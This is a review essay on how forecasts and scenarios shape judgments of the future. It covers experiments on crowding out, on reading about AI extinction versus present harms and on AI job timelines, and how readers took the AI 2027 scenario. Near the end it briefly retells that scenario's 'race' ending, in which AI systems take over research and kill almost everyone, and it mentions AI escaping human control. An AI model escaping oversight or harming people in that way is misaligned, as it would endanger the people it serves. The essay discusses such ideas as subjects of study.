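A forecast can also mislead people by leaving things out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief such as vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems".

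A second group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition or mischief. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems", raising it to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Instead, they assigned about 33 of every 100 failures to the other branches still shown. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

On a more charitable interpretation, someone who sees no ignition branch might remember the ignition but count its faults under the battery. She might also trust the people who drew the diagram to have included the main causes. That trust is usually sensible, but it could mislead someone reading a scenario report. If a report describes fast, moderate and slow AI progress and ends with a line for "other developments", the director may assume that the writers considered a cyberattack on benefit payments and found it unimportant,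 when they may never have thought about it.

The pruned diagram drew attention away from what it omitted, even though it wasn't a gripping story and was no more vivid than the full version. A dull table of three scenarios could therefore also draw attention away from a fourth.

In *The Role of Mental Simulation in Judgments of Likelihood*, Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997) reported that people who considered only one causal path to an outcome judged that path more likely than people who considered several did. This fits the idea that a story seems more likely when people have no alternatives in mind. But when people come up with the paths themselves, the judgment may come first, because someone who already finds one explanation convincing has little reason to look for others.

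### Explaining a different outcome

If people overrate an outcome because they have considered no others, explaining a second outcome might correct their judgment. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments. Some participants explained one hypothetical outcome of an event and others explained two, and then all judged how likely the possible outcomes were.

Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. Participants who explained two outcomes seemed to go on to consider others that nobody had mentioned. So the director might not need to work through each of her four futures. After reading about AI layoffs, she could write down why local firms might adopt AI slowly, and this might lead her to think about a recession too. But the second outcome has to be plausible, since its plausibility affected how well the method worked in the third experiment.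 If she explains why every firm in the region might give up computers, she will probably go back to expecting the layoffs.

Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggest that considering an alternative reduces bias because it makes people less certain and less reliant on how easily they can imagine an outcome. They propose that parole boards state reasons for the opposite decision before they vote. A budget committee could do the same in ten minutes.

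Working through many alternatives can create a different problem, in which people give too much probability to too many of them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described scenario exercises in which experts on Canada and Japan imagined many possible futures for those countries. As the experts broke the possibilities into more detailed scenarios, their probabilities rose to a total above 100%, as support theory predicts.

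Tetlock found that the exercises led the experts he called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, to inflate their probabilities more than the hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, and their willingness to take many stories seriously normally helps them, but in these exercises it led them to judge too many stories likely at once.

The director would plan for too many futures, which is the opposite of crowding out. Suppose that after a day of scenario exercises she puts AI layoffs at 45%, a recession at 40%, slow adoption at 35% and a cyberattack at 30%. If exactly one of these will be her main problem, the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 150%. An office that plans for everything above 25% would plan for all four. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 30%, 27%, 23% and 20%, which leaves only AI layoffs and a recession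 above the cut-off.

That division is a rough correction because it assumes that the exercise inflated her estimates for every future by the same proportion. Her estimate for a cyberattack that took up three hours of the day may have risen more than the one for a recession that got twenty minutes. She could compare the new figures with estimates she wrote down that morning, and ask what evidence she had learned about each future since then.

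Hirt and Markman's method is compatible with Tetlock's warning, because explaining one or two alternatives can make people less convinced by a single story, while dozens of detailed scenarios can make them all seem likely. The experiments don't establish how many alternatives are best. However many she uses, the director should check that her probabilities add up to 100%.

### Newer tests with plans fixed in advance

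Many of the classic experiments used small samples and let researchers choose among several ways to analyse the results. In preregistered experiments, researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction. Direct preregistered replications of Carroll's and Gregory's experiments are hard to find. The closest substitutes are studies of similar questions about other futures, and their results are weaker and more mixed.

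In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) randomly divided 277 people in Norway into four groups. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and suddenly hearing explosions and shooting. Another imagined that the same thing had happened on a past holiday. A third thought of three terror attacks that could occur abroad, without putting themselves in the scene. The fourth had no thinking task. Everyone then rated the risk of six kinds of attack from 1 to 7.

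The researchers expected the first group to give the highest ratings, but its average was 2.67, almost the same as the 2.64 average of the people who had imagined nothing. The people who thought about attacks in the abstract had the highest average, 3.05, although the overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The imagining itself seems to have worked, since people who pictured the future attack rated their thoughts as more vivid (5.56 on a seven-point scale) than people who thought of examples did (4.49).

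Bø and Wolff suggest that terror attacks may already be so familiar from the news that imagining another adds little. If so, a vivid AI scenario would affect people who have never pictured such a future more than people who have read dozens of scenarios. But the study's sample was only large enough to reliably detect medium-sized effects, not small ones. Participants also rated "risk", which mixes how likely an attack is with how bad it would be, so the result doesn't directly contradict Carroll's.

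Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, also measured a small choice involving real money. They showed US parents two versions of the year 2050, one in which society acts on climate change and one in which it does little. Some parents read both as a formal policy document. Others read AI-generated letters describing the same futures, written as if by an unnamed person or by their own child as an adult. The main analysis included the 1,654 parents who read both futures.

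The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, but had no detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, average support was 0.01 points lower with the stranger's letter and 0.05 points lower with the child's than in the policy-document group. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters raised the share who donated by three or four percentage points, which could easily be chance.

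In an analysis they had not preregistered, Powdthavee and colleagues found that the letters lowered the perceived likelihood of the good future, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale after the stranger's letter and by 0.30 after the child's. The perceived likelihood of the bad future barely changed, which suggests that parents did not simply shift belief from one future to the other. Perhaps the letters made the good future seem harder to achieve, because they described daily life in detail and so gave parents more to doubt. This explanation is a guess, though it would fit Sherman and colleagues' experiment.

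The likelihood result is exploratory, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it. The exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable. After removing unreliable responses, the researchers had 2,422 parents, and they then excluded those who hadn't read both futures. That left 659 in the policy-document group, 515 in the stranger's-letter group and 480 in the child's-letter group. If the groups began at about the same size, roughly 82% of the first group remained, but only 59% of the last. The exclusion rule was preregistered, but parents who finished two letters from an imaginary child may differ from parents who finished a policy document.

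The letters also didn't score higher on the study's measures of vividness, so the experiment is a good test of whether emotional, personal letters change policy support, but a weaker test of the effect of vividness.

A more personal method produced larger effects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. Users describe their circumstances, and the system drafts an opening and suggests short continuations as they write. The first of two preregistered experiments had 1,007 participants. Some wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because the government had cut grants for medical training. Others read a professionally written story about science funding, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second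 experiment had 894 participants and used a cyberattack on satellites as the event.

The table compares people who wrote the personal story with each of the other groups. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. An effect of 0.36 means the average writer of the personal story scored higher than about 64% of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
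|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness is nearly the same for both topics, but the effect on policy support differs. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. But the second experiment also replaced the first's two attitude questions with questions about the subject's importance, spending priorities and opposition to budget cuts, so the topic may not explain the whole difference. In the science experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the subject and hardly changed among the rest, which fits Bø and Wolff's suggestion about familiarity.

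The comparison with reading in the science experiment also can't separate the effect of a story's plot from the effect of how personal it was. The professional story was about a girl whom a new therapy cured of cancer, while participants with the system wrote about harm from funding cuts. The measures of closeness and support also don't show how likely participants thought the events were. A person can feel that a satellite attack would hit her hard, and want the government to prevent it, without thinking one is likely.

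Vivid imagining might help people judge risk better if they also have the numbers. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 work in which pairing facts with imagined consequences improved how people perceived the pandemic's risks. Publishers may therefore help readers judge risk better by putting a probability next to each scenario than by publishing only the story or only the number.

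Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied how people choose when they believe an AI system has already predicted their choice. Participants could take either Box B alone or both boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both always paid $1 more. In the first of four preregistered studies, 41% took only Box B when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents.

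The paper's title describes this as a narrowing of the futures people consider, but the experiment measured which box they took. Some philosophers would also defend taking only Box B if the predictor is good enough. In another of the studies, based on everyday situations, predictions by human experts had a somewhat stronger effect than AI predictions. So the results are better evidence that people defer to a predictor than that AI forecasts have a special influence.

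One of the studies produced a self-fulfilling forecast. The system predicted in all five rounds that certain participants would take both boxes, so their Box B was always empty. Fewer and fewer of them took only Box B, presumably because it paid nothing, and the prediction became more accurate without changing. A forecast about the job market could also fulfil itself through incentives. If firms stop training clerks because they expect AI to replace them, school-leavers have a good reason to avoid clerical work, even if they think the forecast was wrong.

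### From a judgment to a budget

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Participants using the As-If Machine wrote for about six minutes, and parents in the climate study spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey. The director may think about an AI scenario for months, hear about it from colleagues and read replies to it. Repetition could strengthen the effect, as it did for imagined social events, but the replies could weaken it, as a second explanation did for Hirt and Markman's participants. An effect that fades within a day could still matter if she reads the scenario on the morning of a budget meeting.

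Most participants were also students, local residents or people recruited online, with no responsibility for the futures they judged. The forecasters at the 1982 congress, the mechanics and Tetlock's experts were exceptions, but they made errors too. However, they answered as individuals, whereas the director has to defend her estimate to a finance officer who remembers the last recession and may suggest the missing alternative unprompted.

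The larger gap is that these experiments don't show how people's judgments about the future affect how they prepare for it. When participants had money at stake, they bought a television service, gave away 50 cents, bet on a die or chose between boxes. They never had to spend less on preparing for one future in order to prepare for another.

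## Experiments in which people read about AI futures

The best-known claim about crowding out in AI is that warnings about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies. If the claim is right, people who read about extinction should become less worried about present harms. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different texts.

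### Extinction and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk, meaning a possible catastrophe for all of humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

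The experiments ran between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 US participants, the second 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third 4,800 from the US. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up two judgments, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third experiment.

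The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed participants' ratings. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
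| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
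| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the evidence for this is weaker on the ten-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven effects on this concern were increases, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance.

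The seventh supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify dismissing the result. The effect's absence from the third experiment, which was larger, is a better reason for doubt. The figures from that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall of 0.42 but not a small one.

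The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce, so something about the second experiment may have affected its result. Half of its participants were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm, whereas those in the third experiment rated all of them. Either difference could explain the gap, but it is possible that neither does.

If the effect is real, it suggests that one future can crowd out another by making it seem less serious, without making it seem less likely. A biased hiring system, for example, may look trivial next to human extinction. Similarly, the director of the employment office could keep her estimate of the chance of a recession at 30% and still come to see recessions as a minor problem.

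Participants also didn't find extinction very likely, so they had little reason to let it displace their other worries. In the third experiment, they rated existential risks well below immediate harms on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact.

### Earlier and later dates

A forecast can also change how soon people expect something to happen. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten jobs in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group got no timeline.

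In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics*, Menon and Zhang report that reading shorter timelines for AI generally did not increase people's concern about job loss. Nor did it increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, those participants were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences still did not differ.

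*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, adds that people hardly changed their estimates of when job losses would happen. Only the group that read the date 2060 was significantly more worried about losing work. That is the opposite of what someone might expect from a warning, since most people who read that date in 2024 could assume they would be retired or close to it by then.

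Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a date two years away, but they did not test this. The difference between the two groups may also be smaller than it seems. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another doesn't, even if the two don't differ significantly from each other. The 2026 group might have been almost as worried as the 2060 group, with a difference from the control group that fell just short of statistical significance.

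The null result on policy is more informative, because the sample was fairly large. If each of the four groups had 610 people, a comparison of two groups would usually detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. An effect as large as the one in the As-If Machine's satellite experiment (0.54 standard deviations) would almost certainly have shown up, but an effect smaller than 0.16 could have gone unnoticed.

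Still, 34 years is a large change in the date. A director who reacted like these respondents would want about the same retraining budget whether AI was going to replace her clerks in two years or after most of them had retired.

### Readings for experts and messages for campaigns

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) They rated nine statements, read a short text, and then rated the statements again. Before reading, 42% agreed with the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

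The texts took less than five minutes to read. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's excerpt had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

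Field thinks this may be because experts have stable, coherent worldviews, but a simpler explanation is that the sample was too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than 0.8 standard deviations. Asking people the same questions before and after the reading makes the experiment more sensitive, but it still can't distinguish a modest effect from none. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

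Some of the experts' comments suggest why a detailed scenario might not persuade them. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. An expert who knows why a trend might stop can reject a scenario at the step that convinces lay readers.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, wanted to find messages that would get the public to demand stronger policies on AI risk. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

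Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people are more concerned about immediate harms. The result is useful for a campaign, but the method only ranks messages against each other. Someone who would write to her representative after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would ignore them all. So the low rank of existential risk doesn't show that those messages have no effect, let alone that they reduce concern about jobs.

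The message most likely to make someone sign a petition isn't necessarily the one that gives the most accurate idea of what will happen, which matters for anyone who wants to use the test's results to inform people. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared a lot about jobs but often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Someone with this view might prepare for AI by taking a course without ever supporting a retraining programme, and a survey about policies would miss that preparation.

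### From opinions to plans

Some newer experiments measure a broader range of policy demands, or measure plans and behaviour. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

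In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A short text about the future can therefore change policy views, even though the dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not. One likely reason is that these statements included arguments for a response, whereas Menon and Zhang varied only the date of the change. The question about intervention was also broader than Menon and Zhang's. When people chose among specific policies, all three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, so bringing up the subject may have had some effect by itself.

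Battiston and colleagues then gave people a chance to sign a petition on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% of the sample did, even though signing was free. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were also about three percentage points less willing to sign than the control group. An employment office that planned its courses around what people say in surveys could end up with far fewer students than it expected.

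Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, asked full-time workers in the United States and Japan about their own plans in May and June 2024. Some workers read that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and others read 47%. Workers in both countries changed their expectations of job replacement. In Japan, those who came to expect more replacement also became more willing to use AI at work. In the United States, workers' willingness to use AI or learn about it did not change.

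The two figures shown to workers came from studies that estimated how many jobs were *exposed* to automation. A job can be exposed because AI could do much of the work, and still exist twenty years later. Aoki and colleagues thought people would find "exposed" ambiguous, so they wrote "replaced" instead, which changed what the figures meant. They acknowledged that the change could make AI sound worse.

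One experiment studied employers, whose decisions are closer to the director's. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated how much of the work in four occupations could be automated. Some then saw estimates from the research institute of the German Federal Employment Agency, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

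The advisers had underestimated these figures. Those who saw them raised their estimates, especially for the lower-skilled jobs, and were more likely to plan further training for their staff. But they did not change their hiring or firing plans, and Brüll and colleagues found no change in vacancies when they checked job advertisements.

A firm that believes software could do all of a clerk's core tasks may still have reason to hire and train clerks. The institute's figures describe what existing technology could do, not when firms will use it. Fees in German tax advice are largely fixed, so a firm can profit from automation by having the same clerks serve more clients. Training is also easier to reverse than a dismissal, and it is useful if automation comes slowly. The result doesn't show whether the extra training would replace anything else.

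Evidence is mixed on whether workers change their training plans when they learn how automatable their jobs are. Brüll and colleagues cite an experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues in which workers changed their training intentions, and one by Golin and Rauh in which similar information increased support for redistribution but had limited effects on plans to retrain.

Saving is another way to prepare, but the evidence on it is only correlational. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026) uses surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the next year, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as income. If people prepared for unemployment by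 saving, the worried workers should have expected to save more. Many of them may already have been short of money, which could explain both their worry and their lower expected saving.

Students may be changing their plans too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one who kept analytics only as a minor so she could focus on critical thinking and interpersonal skills. It also cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Neither shows how forecasts affect choices, but researchers have registered several trials that could. *Adapting to AI*, scheduled to start in April 2026, will give undergraduates information about AI's effects on occupations and link their answers to university records. *Career Choices under Incomplete Information* will link German students' expectations to register data on how they fare in the job market.

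Two others, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* and *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, focus on preferences and intended choices and are due to end in December 2026. None of the four has results yet. Choosing a degree is a good test of crowding out because enrolling in one subject, such as nursing, usually means giving up another, such as accounting.

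### How far the null results reach

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, in which ordinary people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. A participant can rate both dangers at nine out of ten, so more concern about one need not mean less about the other, and reading about one may even alert her to the other. In the first experiment, AI's perceived capability for existential harm rose by 0.28 and for immediate harm by 0.18, so concern about immediate harms may have grown while becoming a slightly smaller share of the total.

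Staff time and money are much closer to fixed. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings a year and adds two on extinction, it has to drop two others, even if its members are still worried about biased hiring software. The distraction claim could therefore be true of the committee even if it is false of the public. It could also be false of both if interest in extinction persuades parliament to create a second committee. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't settle this. Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking participants to divide a fixed sum among several dangers, though participants still wouldn't have to close a real programme.

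The experiment also compared two dangers from the same technology. Someone who reads that AI could escape human control may well become more suspicious of AI in general, including the system that screens her job application. Reading about extinction gives her no similar reason to worry about a recession or a slow year for AI adoption. The director's recession fund is therefore more vulnerable than concern about AI bias, and neither of the two main experiments tested a case like the fund.

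Five headlines are also much weaker than a long scenario. Participants read that a catastrophe could happen, but not how it would unfold, and they rated the dangers soon afterwards. A long scenario gives readers causes, dates and people to remember. Investors appear to have reacted to one such scenario in 2026, an essay about AI and the economy by Citrini Research. But a longer text also contains more steps to disbelieve, as the experts' comments to Field suggest, so it wouldn't necessarily have the same effect on a larger scale.

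It also matters whether participants were responsible for planning for other people. Most, as in the laboratory experiments, were not. The German tax advisers were, and they responded with more training but no change in hiring. If the director did the same, she might add a short course for clerks and leave the recession fund and the backup system unchanged. However, a tax firm can pay for a course out of higher expected profits, while her budget stays at $10 million.

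Both main studies also took place in the first half of 2024, before people had seen much of what AI can now do. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, although Hartley and colleagues found that generative AI had no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs. Fear of job loss was about three percentage points higher among workers who used AI for ten more hours a week, even among people in similar occupations.

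These workers might react differently to an early date, but it isn't obvious in which direction. If Menon and Zhang are right that a forecast of 2026 seemed implausible in 2024, a forecast two years ahead should cause more worry now that more people have watched AI do part of their job. If Bø and Wolff's suggestion about terror attacks also applies to AI, familiarity should make another warning less effective. Repeating the experiment with 2028 as the early date, and asking participants how much they believed it, would help show which explanation is right.

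## How readers took AI 2027 in different ways

The experiments on reading about AI used a few headlines or a short passage. AI 2027 is a much longer scenario that has reached a large audience, and many readers have published what they took it to claim. Its authors have also published their own beliefs in detail, so we can check these interpretations against what the authors meant. People who write articles and blog posts aren't typical readers, though, so their writing is better evidence of which interpretations exist than of how common they are.

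*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story about the next few years in dated instalments, roughly month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland led the all-time rankings of a forecasting programme at RAND. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on the scenario with them, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its programming, then its research, and build ever more capable successors. In one of the story's two endings, "race", AI kills almost everyone. In the other, "slowdown", people survive and go on to settle the solar system.

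*AI 2027* says that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it isn't recommending any of the events it describes. It encouraged readers to argue with the scenario and included a plan to award thousands of dollars for the best alternatives. Daniel Kokotajlo hoped that many branching scenarios would stop people from treating one story as certain. But he told the writer Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that only about 15 people entered and that most of the entries were poor. The contest therefore did little to make other futures as easy to imagine as the one in *AI 2027*.

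### The most likely year and the median year

The title caused a lot of confusion. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI (their mode), but their medians were later. They explained this in a note added to the website on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had hinted at it on the first day with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

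An invented forecast shows how far apart the two years can be.

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031–35 | 18% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | – |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2029, because the running total passes 50% during that year. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is a 72% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of it.

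If a reporter writes down a forecaster's modal year in 2025 and her median a few months later, AGI will seem to have slipped by two years although she hasn't changed her mind. Medians also move later as time passes without AGI. Suppose she gave a 28% chance to AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027, both years go by without it, and she learns nothing else. She removes those 28 points and keeps the rest in proportion. Half of the remaining 72 points is 36, and counting from the start of 2028, she reaches that total in the middle of 2031. Her median has moved by about two years because of an outcome she had always thought more likely than not.

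### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024, and it was still 2027 a year later. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). So the year in the title was his median for most of the time he was writing. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

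The table lists both men's medians from the group's later posts. The milestone changes partway down, so only rows with the same milestone are comparable. As before, the group uses "AGI" to mean AI that matches top human experts, and "Automated Coder" to mean AI that could replace a company's software engineers. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

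| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
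| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later throughout 2025. In December, the AI Futures Project released *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. This was in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

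The forecasts then began to move back toward earlier dates. On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a grading of the scenario's predictions for 2025, and by April it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story. It calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at that pace. The length of software tasks that AI can complete had also kept growing quickly with new models. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, at an 80% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year.

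In August the AI Futures Project (2026) raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% and moved its dates slightly earlier. The larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

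Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, the evaluation group, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If METR is right, the real acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors.

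The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also thought people who had followed what the companies were reporting should have revised their dates months sooner. On his account, part of the jump in the table's last row comes from forecasters catching up with old evidence.

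### A postponed doomsday

In January 2026, when the authors' forecast dates were at their latest, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of the end of the world. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the coverage. According to the list, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had wrongly implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with a date produced by running the new model at its median settings. These four had also treated the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's settings.

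Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller delay. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later since publication, and Lifland's about three and a half. However, the group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so a careful journalist would have had trouble making the right comparison. The group's announcement of the model had also mentioned three to five years, but for coding rather than AGI. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese editor Isshiki (一色) reported a delay of about four years. He attributed it to physical limits such as electricity and chips, whereas the group had emphasised that it now expected AI to help less with research.

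The forecast changed further as other outlets retold the Guardian's story. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, kept the details that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that some of the team expected later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) instead described the scenario as only one of the possibilities, which is a much weaker claim.

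In Croatia, Bug.hr's article *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* said in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. But even in AI 2027's race ending, AI doesn't kill humanity until 2030. A subheading in the article said that AI destruction is no longer predicted. The new model forecast when AI would reach milestones in coding and superintelligence, but it didn't estimate a date for human extinction. That omission is no reason to think extinction is less likely.

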